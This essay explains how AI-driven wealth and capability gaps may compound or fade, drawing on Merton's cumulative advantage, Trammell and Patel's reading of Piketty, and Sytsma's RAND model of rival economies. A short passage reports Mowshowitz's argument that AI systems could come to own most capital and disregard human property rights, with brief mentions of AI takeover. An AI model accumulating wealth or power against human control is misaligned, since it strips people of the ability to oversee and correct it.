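# Compounding returns to AI capability: when early advantages grow and when they fade

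## How an advantage compounds

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can earn money for the people, firms and countries that own them, and the owners can spend part of it on better systems. If the better systems earn more, the gains compound. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, because having more now raises the rate at which one gains more. Owners start from very unequal positions, so a loop that favours whoever is ahead could turn a modest early lead into a lasting one. Imitation, falling returns or taxes could also erode that lead. Which of these happens depends on the strength of a few links in the loop, and economists and AI researchers disagree about several of them.

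### Two owners and one loop

Anna and Ben are hypothetical business owners, and all figures about them here and below are invented. Anna has $20 million and Ben has $10 million. Each runs an insurance business that uses AI to price its policies, and each spends a tenth of their wealth on AI every year, which is $2 million for Anna and $1 million for Ben. Most of that money buys compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. With more compute, Anna can train a system of higher capability, meaning one that performs its task better. Her system judges risks more accurately than Ben's, so she loses less on each policy and earns more on each dollar in the business. Her wealth grows, which increases her AI budget for the next year.

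*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, describes a similar cycle between rival economies. Better technology allows wider use, income from that use pays for more hardware, and experience running the systems at scale helps improve them. That last step gives Anna a second source of advantage, because a larger insurer also has more claims for its system to learn from.

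Capital is whatever brings its owner an income over time, such as machines, buildings, software, data centres, and shares or bonds that give a claim on them. The return on capital is the yearly income as a percentage of the capital's value, so $4 million a year on $20 million is a return of 20%. Depreciation is the yearly loss of value through wear and obsolescence. Returns below are net of depreciation, because an owner who ignores it will think the business is growing when it is only replacing old equipment. In Sytsma's model, where investment adjusts quickly, owners add capital until the last unit earns just enough to cover the interest rate plus depreciation, so equipment with a short life has to earn a lot before it adds to wealth.

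If Anna used her larger budget only to run twice as many copies of the system Ben has, she would serve twice as many customers with twice the capital, and her rate of return would be the same as his. Capability therefore means how well a system performs, regardless of how many copies are running. A better system raises the return on every dollar Anna has in the business. The loop favours the richer owner to the extent that money buys *better* AI and better AI raises the rate of return.

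### Merton and the Matthew effect

The idea of cumulative advantage comes from the study of scientists. The sociologist Robert K. Merton drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968). The laureates repeatedly told her that famous scientists get too much credit for joint papers, and for discoveries that several people make independently, while their unknown colleagues get too little. Merton named this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have much are given more and those who have little lose even that. He acknowledged in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) that he had relied so heavily on Zuckerman's material that she should have been his co-author.

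Unfair credit compounds because scientists can convert a reputation into laboratories, money and good students, and then use these to do work that adds to the reputation. Merton saw the same process in whole institutions and called it the principle of cumulative advantage, by which "the rich get richer at a rate that makes the poor become relatively poorer". He reported that six American universities had trained 22% of the country's PhDs in the physical and biological sciences, but 69% of the PhDs who later won a Nobel prize.

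Numbers like these are inconclusive, because good universities may just be good at picking talented students. A study by Stephen Cole, which Merton cites in the later paper, comes closer to isolating the effect. Cole compared physics papers of roughly equal quality, judged by how often other physicists eventually cited them, and found that those by more eminent physicists were more likely to be cited within a year. Reputation had a modest effect on how quickly work was recognized, beyond the effect of its merit.

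Merton also asked why the process had not gone further. Harvard was 350 years old and Columbia 230, but those two and Rockefeller University together had only about a third of the American laureates on their staff within five years of the prize. He offered some reasons, which he admitted were speculative. Gifted young researchers may not want to stay in the shadow of their teachers. A rich university has to divide its money among many departments, so a poorer one can win in a single field by concentrating on it. Governments come under pressure to spread research money more widely. Merton's definition of cumulative advantage allows for such limits, since gaps widen only until opposing processes dampen them.

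His two papers allow a rough check on whether an advantage keeps growing. In 1962, ten institutions received 38% of federal support, according to a source he quotes in the first paper. In 1981, ten universities received about 28% of federal money for academic research and development, according to the second. The two figures may not cover the same spending, so they don't establish that the share fell, but they give no sign that it grows without limit.

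### Equal sums, equal rates and unequal rates

"The rich get richer" can describe several different patterns. If Anna and Ben each gain the same sum every year, the difference between their fortunes stays the same and the ratio shrinks. If both fortunes grow at the same percentage rate, which economists call proportional growth, the difference grows and the ratio stays the same. The difference and the ratio both grow only if the larger fortune grows at a higher rate. The table follows them for ten years, with Anna starting at $20 million and Ben at $10 million.

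| Growth each year | Anna after ten years | Ben after ten years | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million each | $40m | $30m | $10m | 1.3 : 1 |
| 20% each | $124m | $62m | $62m | 2 : 1 |
| Anna 22%, Ben 18% | $146m | $52m | $94m | 2.8 : 1 |
| Anna 10%, Ben 15% | $52m | $40m | $11m | 1.3 : 1 |

The last row is the confusing one. Ben's fortune is growing faster and catching up with Anna's in relative terms, but the difference between them is larger after ten years than at the start. In the first year Anna gains 10% of $20 million, which is $2 million, and Ben gains 15% of $10 million, which is $1.5 million. The difference widens as long as Anna gains more dollars each year than Ben. It peaks in the seventh year at about $12 million, then falls, and Ben overtakes her in the sixteenth. Someone who looked only at dollars in the first few years would conclude that Anna was pulling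 away.

Ratios may not be the best measure of an advantage, because the absolute gap can grow while the ratio stays the same. In *The Matthew Effect*, Rigney (2010) describes two savers who start with $1,000 and $100 and both earn 10% a year. After ten years they have $2,594 and $259. The ratio is still ten to one, but the difference has grown from $900 to $2,335. Rigney calls this a relative Matthew effect, because people spend dollars and not percentages. (In an absolute Matthew effect, the poor lose outright, as when a debtor's interest payments enrich the lender.) The difference matters in the second row of the table, where by the tenth year Anna could pay for a $100 million data centre and Ben could not, although neither could at the start and the ratio between them never changed.

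The ratio, however, determines each owner's share of their combined wealth, and inflation does not affect it. Most importantly, it stays constant when everybody grows at the same rate, so a change in it means that one side is growing faster than the other, which is the point at issue in a dispute about compounding. From here on, "gap" therefore means the natural logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower. A ratio of 1:1 is a gap of zero, 2:1 is a gap of 0.69 and 4:1 is a gap of 1.39, so each doubling of the ratio adds the same amount. "Divergence" means that the gap tends to widen by itself, and "convergence" means that it tends to shrink by itself.

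Sociologists of science found the same distinction when they tested Merton's idea. Allison, Long and Krauze (1982) showed that a mathematical model of cumulative advantage does not by itself imply rising inequality, but that inequality rises once the rate of advantage differs between people. In their data on chemists and biochemists, inequality in the number of papers published increased as a cohort grew older, but inequality in the number of citations did not. So the argument for divergence needs a reason why the owner who is ahead should grow at a higher rate, in addition to evidence that AI earns money and that owners reinvest it.

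### How strong the loop has to be

A small model makes this requirement precise. It starts from the idea of elasticity, which is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Two elasticities matter for Anna and Ben. One is the elasticity of capability to spending. If it is 0.4, an owner who doubles the AI budget gets a system that is about 32% more capable. The other is the elasticity of returns to capability. If that is 0.5, the more capable system raises the rate of return by about 15% (from 20% to 23%, say). The product of the two, here 0.2, is the elasticity of the rate of return to spending. Call it θ. Provided that Anna and Ben spend the same share of their wealth on AI and reinvest the same share of their income, θ also measures how an owner's growth rate rises with wealth:

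growth rate of an owner = g × (owner's wealth ÷ typical wealth)^θ

Typical wealth here is the geometric mean of the two owners' wealth, about $14 million at the start, and g is the growth rate of someone with that much. With θ = 0.2 and g = 20% a year, Anna's wealth grows at 21.4% and Ben's at 18.7%. If θ were zero, both would grow at the same rate and the ratio between them would not change. If θ were negative, larger fortunes would grow at lower rates. In the extreme case where everyone gained the same sum, θ would be −1.

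Against this works diffusion, the spread of a leader's technology to followers. Ben may copy Anna's methods, hire her engineers, read what they publish or buy a similar system from a supplier a year later at a lower price. Suppose that diffusion removes a fixed proportion λ of the remaining gap each year. When the two owners are not too far apart, the two forces combine into a single rule:

yearly change in the gap = (θ × g − λ) × gap

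The gap widens if θ × g is greater than λ and shrinks if it is smaller. With the values above, θ × g is 0.04. The diffusion rate λ is easiest to understand as a half-life, the time a technology gap would take to close by half if nothing else acted on it. Sytsma gives the example of a rate of 0.14 a year, which corresponds to a half-life of about five years. At that rate, Anna's lead of 2:1 shrinks to about 1.3:1 in ten years. If diffusion is much slower, with λ = 0.02 and a half-life of about 35 years, her lead grows to about 2.3:1 over the same period. At λ = 0.04, a half-life of about 17 years, the ratio stays at 2:1.

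These values are illustrative, and the outcome is sensitive to them. With a five-year half-life, θ would have to be above 0.69, or g above 69% a year, for the lead to grow. When everything grows faster, a given percentage advantage in the growth rate amounts to more percentage points each year, so a general boom in AI can turn a shrinking gap into a widening one even if θ stays the same.

The calculation holds g fixed, which is a strong assumption over any long period. Growth may speed up as an economy gets larger, as some theories predict, or slow down as owners use up their best investments. The calculation treats diffusion just as crudely. If Anna's lead reached 100:1, Ben would have much more to copy and might close the gap proportionally faster than he did at 2:1. Sytsma points out that with this sort of catch-up, the gap would approach a very large but finite size instead of growing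 forever. A bounded gap, which persists but settles at a finite size, is a third possibility besides divergence and convergence. With the example's slow diffusion, the rule would take Anna's lead from 2:1 to more than 160:1 in a century. Merton warned against this kind of extrapolation, which extends a growth process far beyond the short range over which it holds.

The equation also treats the gaps in capability and wealth as one, but only technology diffuses. When Ben copies Anna's pricing system, her fortune remains twice his until his higher earnings have had time to accumulate. A fuller account would track capability and wealth separately, as Sytsma's model of two rival blocs does for technology, deployment and hardware. The single equation is useful for showing which quantities matter and whether each one widens or narrows the gap, but not for predicting dates.

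θ is also hard to infer from records of who grew faster. Anna may have a higher growth rate because she is richer, which would be the loop, or she may be richer because she is a better manager and has always had a higher growth rate. *Inferring cumulative advantage from longitudinal records* (Gelastopoulos et al., 2023) concluded that data researchers had taken as support for a talent model fit a cumulative advantage model equally well, and vice versa. If management skill explains the difference, a talented newcomer with little money can overtake Anna, but if θ is high, the lack of money also holds back the newcomer's growth rate.

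### Where the disagreements lie

Sytsma contrasts two expectations about artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI that can do any economically valuable task a human can. The first is that it will spread as earlier technologies did, with rivals investing and imitating until the early lead is gone. The second is that it differs from earlier technologies in ways that let a leader entrench its position. In the model, these views correspond to different values of θ, g and λ.

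How much capability extra spending buys is disputed. Doubling compute may bring only a slight improvement, and each further improvement may cost more. But if AI systems can do much of the work of designing their successors, a lead in capability could itself speed up progress. How much money a lead earns is a separate question. A company with a slightly better product might earn slightly more, or it might win most of a rival's customers, depending on whether buyers pay in proportion to quality or simply choose the best product.

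The argument about g concerns the return on capital when capital is abundant. Economists have usually expected returns to fall as machines multiply and the workers who run them become scarce, and fast depreciation of chips and models would lower net returns further. If machines can replace those workers, the scarcity may no longer hold returns down. λ depends largely on how soon a cheap system matches an expensive one, and on whether poorer firms and countries have the means to use it.

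The model doesn't cover people who own no capital. They have nothing to reinvest, and the ratio of Anna's wealth to zero is undefined. Their income comes from wages, and people who agree about Anna and Ben can still disagree about what happens to wages once AI does the same work.

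## The case that wealth gaps widen without limit once machines replace labour

Anna and Ben both need employees, and the scarcity of employees may have limited fortunes like theirs so far, because it raises wages and lowers the return on extra machines. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that advanced AI and robots would remove this limit, and that the largest fortunes would then outgrow the rest indefinitely. Philip Trammell is an economist now at the research organisation Epoch AI, and Dwarkesh Patel hosts an interview podcast. Their essay is a rereading of Thomas Piketty, the French economist who predicted ever-rising inequality in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) without relying on AI. They think his account of the past was wrong, but that inequality will probably keep rising as he predicted.

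### Why accumulation used to correct itself

Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a large war, a spendthrift heir or strong redistribution interrupts it. Rich people save more of their income than poor people. More importantly, they earn higher returns, since a large fund can hire better managers and choose from more investments. He found that larger American university endowments earned higher returns between 1980 and 2010. For Anna and Ben, returns that rise with wealth would mean a θ above zero.

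Trammell and Patel accept these observations but think the argument is missing a step. Concentrated ownership makes incomes much more unequal only if the thing people own brings in a large part of all income. Two firms produce 60–80% of America's carrots, and this has almost no effect on American inequality. The effect of concentrated capital ownership therefore depends on the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers. This share has moved between 20% and 40% in developed countries. If it falls as owners accumulate capital, the rich get a growing part of capital income, but capital income becomes a smaller part of all income.

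Whether it falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily capital replaces labour. It is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital. Economists call the two gross substitutes if the elasticity is above one and gross complements if it is below one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economy has 400 units of capital and an income of 100, of which owners receive 40 and workers 60. The owners then double their capital while the number of workers stays the same. A standard production function gives these results:

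| | Total income | Owners' income | Wages | Capital share | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40% | 10% |
| After, elasticity 0.5 | 125 | 31 | 94 | 25% | 3.9% |
| After, elasticity 2 | 136 | 66 | 70 | 49% | 8.2% |

In the middle row, the owners have twice as much capital as before but less income. Each still had a reason to invest, because one owner's extra machines barely affect the return on everyone else's. Trammell and Patel compare them to people who own all the oases in a desert. An owner who digs another oasis earns more, but if they all keep digging, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls and the people who drink it benefit.

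Trammell and Patel share the standard view that history looks like the middle row. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which consistently found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Among countries at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have also mostly tried to save labour, which would be an odd priority if labour were not the bottleneck. If machines had been able to sustain growth without more workers, each improvement in technology should have permanently raised the growth rate, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries.

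Piketty's evidence for the bottom row is much weaker. Britain and France had less capital relative to output in the middle of the twentieth century than before or since, and their capital share also dipped in that period. If capital and labour were complements, it should have risen. Trammell and Patel offer several other explanations for the dip, including unusually heavy regulation of capital at the time. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who found that the relationship reverses after correcting for depreciation and prices and excluding housing. Piketty has since put more weight on the forces that reduce inequality. In *Thomas Piketty on Creating a More Equal Society*, McLean and Zingales interviewed him about a later, more optimistic book, which documents a movement towards equality since the end of the eighteenth century.

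### When labour is no longer the bottleneck

Trammell and Patel define full automation as a state in which machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and capital is abundant. People might still work, and wages might even be high, but production would not need their labour. Extra robots would remain useful because other robots could do whatever work the new ones required. As long as the return on extra machines exceeds depreciation, owners can keep accumulating capital, and capital's share of income rises towards 100%.

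This step is less certain than it appears in the essay. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell said that automation could in theory raise or lower the capital share. Suppose people want two kinds of things, live performances by human dancers and everything else. If machines make everything else abundant and people quickly get enough of it, its price could fall faster than its quantity rises, and most spending would go to the dancers. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago who joined the same interview, thinks this could extend to ordinary jobs such as a doctor's, if patients will pay extra for a human to deliver the diagnosis.

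Trammell's central prediction is still that the capital share will rise. He notes that people found new things to buy from machines as automation advanced, whereas a Mongolian of the distant past might have predicted that they would soon have all the yurts, yogurt and transport they wanted and would spend the rest of their money on singers. The share of spending that goes to singers stayed negligible. He also points out that people who never get enough of what capital can buy have a reason to save more than those who do. Over time they would own most of the wealth, and their spending would determine the capital share.

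US data don't show such a transition yet. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which Trammell has worked on, follows twelve indicators and reported no decisive evidence of transformation as of July 2026. The capital share was still on its long upward trend. But the project also measures how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to capital across its whole supply chain, which would reach 100% if machines could make more machines without labour at any stage. For electronics, this figure was flat or slightly falling, and Trammell put it at around 50% in the interview. The rising capital share therefore doesn't show that production has stopped depending on workers.

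### From wage inequality to wealth inequality

Most people now live mainly on wages, which are distributed much more equally than wealth. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is the average difference between what two randomly chosen people have, divided by twice the population average. It is 0 if everyone has the same amount and almost 1 if one person in a large population has everything. If a quarter of the people share everything equally and the rest have nothing, it is 0.75.

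Trammell and Patel give US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. (They first gave 0.83 for wealth, from a UBS report that has since gone offline, and corrected it in January 2026.) About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If all income came from capital and everybody held the same mix of assets, income would be proportional to wealth, so the Gini coefficient for income would also rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

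But people don't hold the same mix of assets. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a cheap house in Kansas City doesn't help produce chips, robots or energy. The assets that automation makes more productive are mostly company shares. Trammell and Patel found no direct estimate of the Gini coefficient for public shares, so they derived one from the holdings of American households in 2023. The wealthiest 1% owned 54%, the next 9% owned 39%, the next 40% owned 6% and the bottom half owned 1%. If everyone within each group held the same amount, the coefficient would be 0.90. Trammell and Patel think it is probably well above that because holdings within the top 1% are very unequal.

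Ownership of private companies, whose shares aren't traded on a stock exchange, is even more concentrated. These companies' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% by the time of the essay. The usual explanation is that a growing part of a company's value lies in technology that outsiders find hard to assess. A large investor can afford to examine it privately, while small investors on a public market will pay less for what they can't check. The essay predicted that, other things being equal, this trend would continue. Six months later Trammell was more relaxed. He told Patel that private companies still made up well under 20% of the market value of American companies, excluding tiny ones, and he guessed that ordinary people would find it easier to invest in the whole economy.

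These steps describe a one-time rise in income inequality, from how unequal wages are to how unequal capital ownership is. They don't yet explain why inequality should keep rising.

### The conditions for a stable distribution

According to Trammell and Patel, income inequality after full automation would settle at some high level, such as a Gini coefficient of 0.95, if everyone

- faced the same tax rate,
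- suffered no shocks to their wealth,
- saved the same proportion of their income, and
- earned the same return.

Under these conditions, all fortunes would grow at the same percentage rate, so the ratio between any two would stay constant. Trammell and Patel expect the conditions about saving and returns to fail even if the other two hold.

Unequal saving can widen wealth gaps even when returns are equal. Suppose two families each own $10 million and earn a 20% return, but one saves 90% of its income and the other 70%. If their fortunes grow only through reinvested income, the growth rate is the saving rate times the rate of return, which gives 18% and 14% a year. With continuous compounding, they own about $81 billion and $11 billion after fifty years, a ratio of about 7:1 (about 5.6:1 if they add their income only once a year). After a century of continuous compounding, the ratio is about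 55:1. The second family never becomes poorer, and its fortune grows about a thousandfold in the first fifty years.

The four-percentage-point difference in growth rates is large mostly because the return is high. At a 5% return, the same saving habits would produce growth of 4.5% and 3.5%, and a wealth ratio of only 1.6:1 after fifty years. When machines and labour are complements, returns fall as capital accumulates, which shrinks the effect of unequal saving as fortunes grow, but under full automation returns need not fall.

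The growth rates in this example don't depend on how rich a family is, so θ is zero, but the gap still widens. A newcomer who started with a tenth of the second family's wealth but saved 90% would overtake that family after about 58 years. Trammell and Patel note that the rich have historically saved more than the poor, but their argument doesn't depend on this, since any lasting difference in saving would have the same effect. Patient people who aren't already rich become rich, so unequal saving widens the gap without necessarily protecting those who start ahead.

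Unequal returns protect existing fortunes. Checking whether a private company is worth buying costs about the same for a small stake as for a large one, so only large investors find it worthwhile, and much of the economy's growth comes from young companies that are still private. These companies also create new fortunes at present, because founders and early employees own part of them. Trammell and Patel expect that source of turnover among the rich to disappear once the entrepreneurs are AI systems, because the profits would go to whoever owned the systems. They concede that AI could narrow the difference in returns by making private companies easier to value or helping small savers pool their money, but they think the difference is unlikely to vanish, let alone reverse.

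A rising capital share can speed up the accumulation of wealth as well as concentrate it. In 1955, the economist Nicholas Kaldor linked total saving to the division of income between wages and profits, using a different saving rate for each. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) applies a similar idea to an economy of machines and examines whether the saving generated by that economy can finance its continuation. This becomes easier when income shifts towards non-labour sources, from which more is saved, even where further automation lowers output at the margin.

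### Who inherits

Large fortunes have often shrunk because heirs squandered them or foundations gave them away. Trammell and Patel expect this to become rarer. Families can already set up trusts that pay descendants an income without letting them spend the capital, AI systems may be better than people at sticking to a commitment, and very long lives would postpone inheritance. American foundations generally have to spend 5% of their assets each year, but this would hardly matter if returns were many times higher. It would also become harder to recover from overspending. A family that spends its capital today can rebuild some of it from wages, but in a fully automated economy it might have almost nothing to rebuild from.

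The remaining difference is in how people invest. Individual talent would eventually matter little, because anyone with the same budget could buy the same AI advice, but people would still choose how much risk to take. The Kelly rule gives the amount of risk that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, and therefore its long-run growth rate. Suppose an investment has an even chance each year of gaining 80% or losing 50%, and money outside it earns nothing. The table shows what happens to $1 over fifty years, half of them good and half bad, for investors who each put a fixed share of their wealth into it every year. The numbers are again invented.

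| Part of wealth invested | Growth per year | $1 after fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% | $1.90 |
| 37.5% (Kelly rule) | 2.8% | $3.93 |
| 100% | −5.1% | $0.07 |

The investment gains 15% in an average year, but the investor who puts everything into it is almost wiped out, because an 80% gain doesn't make up for a 50% loss. This investor's average wealth across all possible sequences of years is more than $1,000, but nearly all of that average comes from a few extremely lucky sequences. The cautious investor is safe but falls steadily behind.

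Trammell and Patel use a mathematical result about the Kelly rule. It assumes that everyone saves the same proportion and has access to the same investments, and that at least some people invest roughly as the rule prescribes. Leaving aside some technicalities, the probability that these people own at least 99% of the world's wealth, or any other fraction short of all of it, then approaches one as time passes. If the rich also have access to better investments, the group narrows to those who were richest at the start. They conclude that the people who will inherit the earth are those who start out richest, save the most, follow something like the Kelly rule and can commit themselves and their heirs to doing so. On their account, someone who starts out with little and wants a noticeable share of the future should take *more* risk than the rule prescribes, because that is the only hope of catching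 up, even though such a person will probably go bust.

The result does not include a timescale, and it depends on differences that persist. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, simulated an economy in which some households earn higher returns than others for years at a time. Wealth inequality still settled at a Gini coefficient of about 0.63 without redistributive taxes. The gap stays bounded because wage earners keep buying shares, some households die each year and are replaced by new ones with little wealth, and a household's advantage in returns fades, with a half-life of about eight years at the persistence Wossnig chose. Trammell and Patel instead expect wages to matter less and less, fortunes to outlive their founders, and high returns to stay with the largest fortunes because of their size. If any one of these expectations is wrong, the gap may stop growing.

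### Whether the owners would still be human

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the argument is valid but its premises are absurd. In *Dos Capital*, he lists those premises: people survive and prosper, they remain the main owners of capital, they can still make sensible decisions about it when AI systems far outthink them, and everyone respects private property indefinitely and at any scale. Given these premises, he says, it is "basic math" that the best long-term investors end up with almost everything.

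His objection about ownership applies the argument's own reasoning to AI systems. If wealth goes to whoever saves the most and invests the best, and AI systems are allowed to own property, they should end up with the capital, because they would need to consume little and could invest better than any person. Denying them property would avoid this, but he thinks it would make it hard for them to do business in an economy they largely run. Patel himself made a related point in the June 2026 interview, suggesting that competition would favour firms or AI agents that prefer growth to consumption. Wealth gaps could then widen without any human family coming out ahead.

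Property rights might fail for other reasons too. Laws protect property only as long as whoever holds real power upholds them, and Mowshowitz sees no reason for powerful AI systems to respect human property titles. If voters keep control, he expects them to tax or confiscate the largest fortunes. Trammell and Patel agree that democracies could do this, and consider a global, progressive tax on capital essentially the only way to contain inequality. So their prediction that wealth gaps will widen without limit depends on a government strong enough to protect enormous fortunes but unwilling or unable to redistribute them.

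The authors say in advance that they are exploring what follows if Piketty's model holds in a world where capital drives growth, and that they will not try to combine this with everything else AI might change. They make no claim about when such AI will arrive or how long the growth will last. Limiting the claim this way is a fair answer to the charge that they ignored human extinction or AI takeover, because a conditional argument can be useful even if its conditions are unlikely. It is a weaker defence of their subtitle, which calls Piketty "probably right about the future", because that judgement depends on how likely the conditions are.

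In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) look more closely at whether economic rights can last when most people's work is worth little. They note that rich countries already support many people whose labour earns little, especially the elderly, and that no law of nature prevents this from continuing. They also acknowledge that arrangements which rest on cooperation among the wealthy could collapse after a shock. Large fortunes depend on the same kind of cooperation, which has to last longer when returns are lower. At the families' saving rates, an equal start becomes a wealth ratio of 1,000:1 after about 170 years with a 20% return, or about 35 years with a 100% return.

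## The case that a lead in AI widens by itself

Unequal saving and unequal returns usually take decades to open a wide gap between two fortunes. A lead in AI could grow much faster if being ahead directly helped the leader make further progress. In a RAND report, Sytsma works out when this would happen between two rival economies after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. He says the leader has a "decisive economic advantage" when its early lead reinforces itself, so that the income gap keeps widening and the follower can't restore the balance in time to matter. A leader that is far ahead but losing ground doesn't meet this definition, because the gap is shrinking.

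Sytsma adapted the term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination. Sytsma's version is milder, and he leaves open whether a much richer economy could turn its income into military or political power. He does cite an argument by Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, that one country could become dominant simply by outgrowing the others.

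In a summary of the report, Sytsma also argues that the gap between two economies can widen even when their AI models are equally good, if one economy uses AI much more widely or has far more hardware to run it on. He is responding to people who think DeepSeek-R1 has already shown that leads in AI don't last. That Chinese model, released in January 2025, seemed to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost.

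### Four gaps and three equations

Sytsma follows four gaps between the leader and the follower, each of them the logarithm of a ratio:

- x, the technology gap, in how much a unit of labour produces, whether a person or an AI system supplies it
- z, the deployment gap, in how much labour each economy has per person once it counts the work of AI
- h, the hardware gap, in the chips, data centres and energy that run AI
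- k, the capital gap, in all other productive assets per person.

He assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour. If the leader's AI does nine times as much work as its people, the leader therefore has ten times as much labour as it would without AI. If the follower's AI does four times as much work as its people, the follower has five times as much labour as it would without AI. The deployment gap is the logarithm of ten divided by five, or log 2.

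The gap in income per person, y, combines these:

y = 0.3 × k + 0.7 × (x + z)

The weight of 0.3 is the usual capital share. In the "fast capital" version, investors quickly add machines and buildings wherever capital has become more productive. If capital costs the same in both economies, k and y both then equal x + z. In the "slow capital" version, the leader has to save up for the extra capital. If x + z jumps from zero to 1, the leader's income is at first about twice the follower's and approaches 2.7 times as the capital arrives. At the depreciation rates Sytsma uses, half of the remaining adjustment takes 8 to 14 years.

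Three equations describe how the other gaps change each year:

change in x = φ + λx × x + β × (the smaller of z and h)

change in z = ξ + ρ × x + λz × z − τ × (the excess of z over h, if any)

change in h = ψ + μ × y + λh × h

| Coefficient | What it does | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Give the leader a temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
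| λx | Closes the technology gap through diffusion if negative; widens it if positive, because better AI speeds up the leader's research | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| β | Improves the leader's technology through experience of using it | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | Widens the use of AI as the technology gets better | 0 to 1 |
| λz | Closes the deployment gap, as the leader's market fills up and the follower imitates | −0.36 to −0.09 |
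| τ | Holds deployment back when hardware is short | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | Turns higher income into faster growth of hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| λh | Closes the hardware gap, as the follower builds its own | −0.37 to −0.1 |

In the equation for Anna and Ben, λ was a positive rate of diffusion and had a minus sign in front of it. Sytsma includes the minus sign in the coefficient, so the earlier example of 0.14 a year becomes a λx of −0.14.

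The first equation contains the smaller of z and h because Sytsma assumes that an economy learns only from AI it runs. If the deployment gap is larger than the hardware gap, the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware lead can support, and h replaces z in both learning and income.

### Two loops that need no self-improving AI

Suppose the head start has faded, hardware is ample and λx is negative, so the follower gradually catches up in technology. The lead can still widen through what Sytsma calls the development flywheel, in which wider use improves the technology, which in turn leads to wider use. Anna's system learning from her extra insurance claims would be a small example.

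To find out when the flywheel wins, hold the deployment gap at 1. Experience then adds β to the technology gap each year while diffusion removes a fixed proportion of it. The two balance when the technology gap is β ÷ |λx|, where the bars mean that the minus sign is dropped. By the same reasoning, a technology gap of that size supports a deployment gap ρ ÷ |λz| times as large. After one trip around the loop, the original deployment gap of 1 has become βρ ÷ (λxλz). If this is more than 1, each gap supports a larger version of itself, and the lead widens. So the condition is

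β × ρ > λx × λz

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes a similar loop between companies, in which better models attract more users, whose data improve the models. But in that account, even a market leader's model loses its value quickly if the leader doesn't keep pace with the frontier.

When hardware is scarce, h takes the place of z. With fast capital, the income gap is then x + h, and the equations become:

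change in x = λx × x + β × h

change in h = μ × x + (λh + μ) × h

Higher income pays for hardware, running more hardware improves the technology, and both raise income. The coefficient μ appears twice because extra hardware raises income directly as well as through better technology. Working around this loop in the same way gives a second condition:

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

The coefficient ρ drops out because the leader already wants to deploy more AI than it can run, so wanting even more makes no difference. The result depends instead on how quickly income turns into data centres. A hardware shortage slows the leader down, which might help the follower, but Sytsma points out that it can also become a barrier that only the richer side can afford to cross. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a similar loop from capability through output to compute, which can describe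 a whole economy or the revenue of a single AI firm.

In either case, slow capital adjustment delays the effect on income, but a lead that meets the relevant condition still widens.

### Three worked examples

Sytsma chose several sets of values, which he calls archetypes, to represent different views of AI. In the three below, λx is negative, so any divergence has to come from the loops.

| Archetype | Ample hardware: βρ against λxλz | Scarce hardware: βμ against λx(λh + μ) |
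|---|---|---|
| Development flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04 | 0.09 > 0.02 |
| Scaling wall | 0.005 < 0.0625 | 0.0005 < 0.06 |
| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225 | 0.010 < 0.015 |

In the development flywheel, the technology gap would halve in about three and a half years if left alone, but learning and deployment reinforce each other so strongly that this narrowing has little effect. With unlimited hardware, the gaps would double about every year. The gaps are measured as logarithms, so each doubling squares the ratio, and a 3:1 lead would become 9:1 after about one year and 81:1 after about two.

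Hardware can't keep up with this pace. If the other gaps kept growing this fast, the equations imply that the hardware gap would be only about a fifth of the deployment gap, so the leader would run short of chips and data centres almost at once. The second condition then applies, so the lead still widens but its doubling time increases from one year to about four and a half years.

The scaling wall is the view that extra experience and investment soon stop producing much better AI. Under this view, neither test comes close to being met, and the two economies return to parity.

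The stable gap is the most instructive case because the outcome depends on hardware. With ample hardware the lead would widen, but scarce hardware holds it back. Sytsma describes the result as a gap that persists over the twenty years he simulates, but the gap is closing, with a half-life of about 32 years. Except in borderline cases, a lead in these equations either shrinks to nothing or grows forever once the head start has gone.

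This example also shows that crossing a threshold can make little difference. If β and μ were both 20% higher, the second comparison would become 0.0144 against 0.0135, and the stable gap would count as divergent, but it would take almost two centuries to double. The inequalities determine whether the lead widens, and how fast it changes depends on how far the coefficients are from the threshold.

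In another archetype, the intelligence explosion, λx is 0.1, so the technology gap widens by itself, without either loop. This positive value is an assumption, and the equations don't show whether AI-driven research makes it realistic.

### What the simulations found

Several of the coefficients have no historical precedent, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn uniformly at random from the ranges above. He ran 500 for each combination of four head-start lengths with fast or slow capital. After the head start, the leader's outside advantages fade and the feedback loops determine the outcome.

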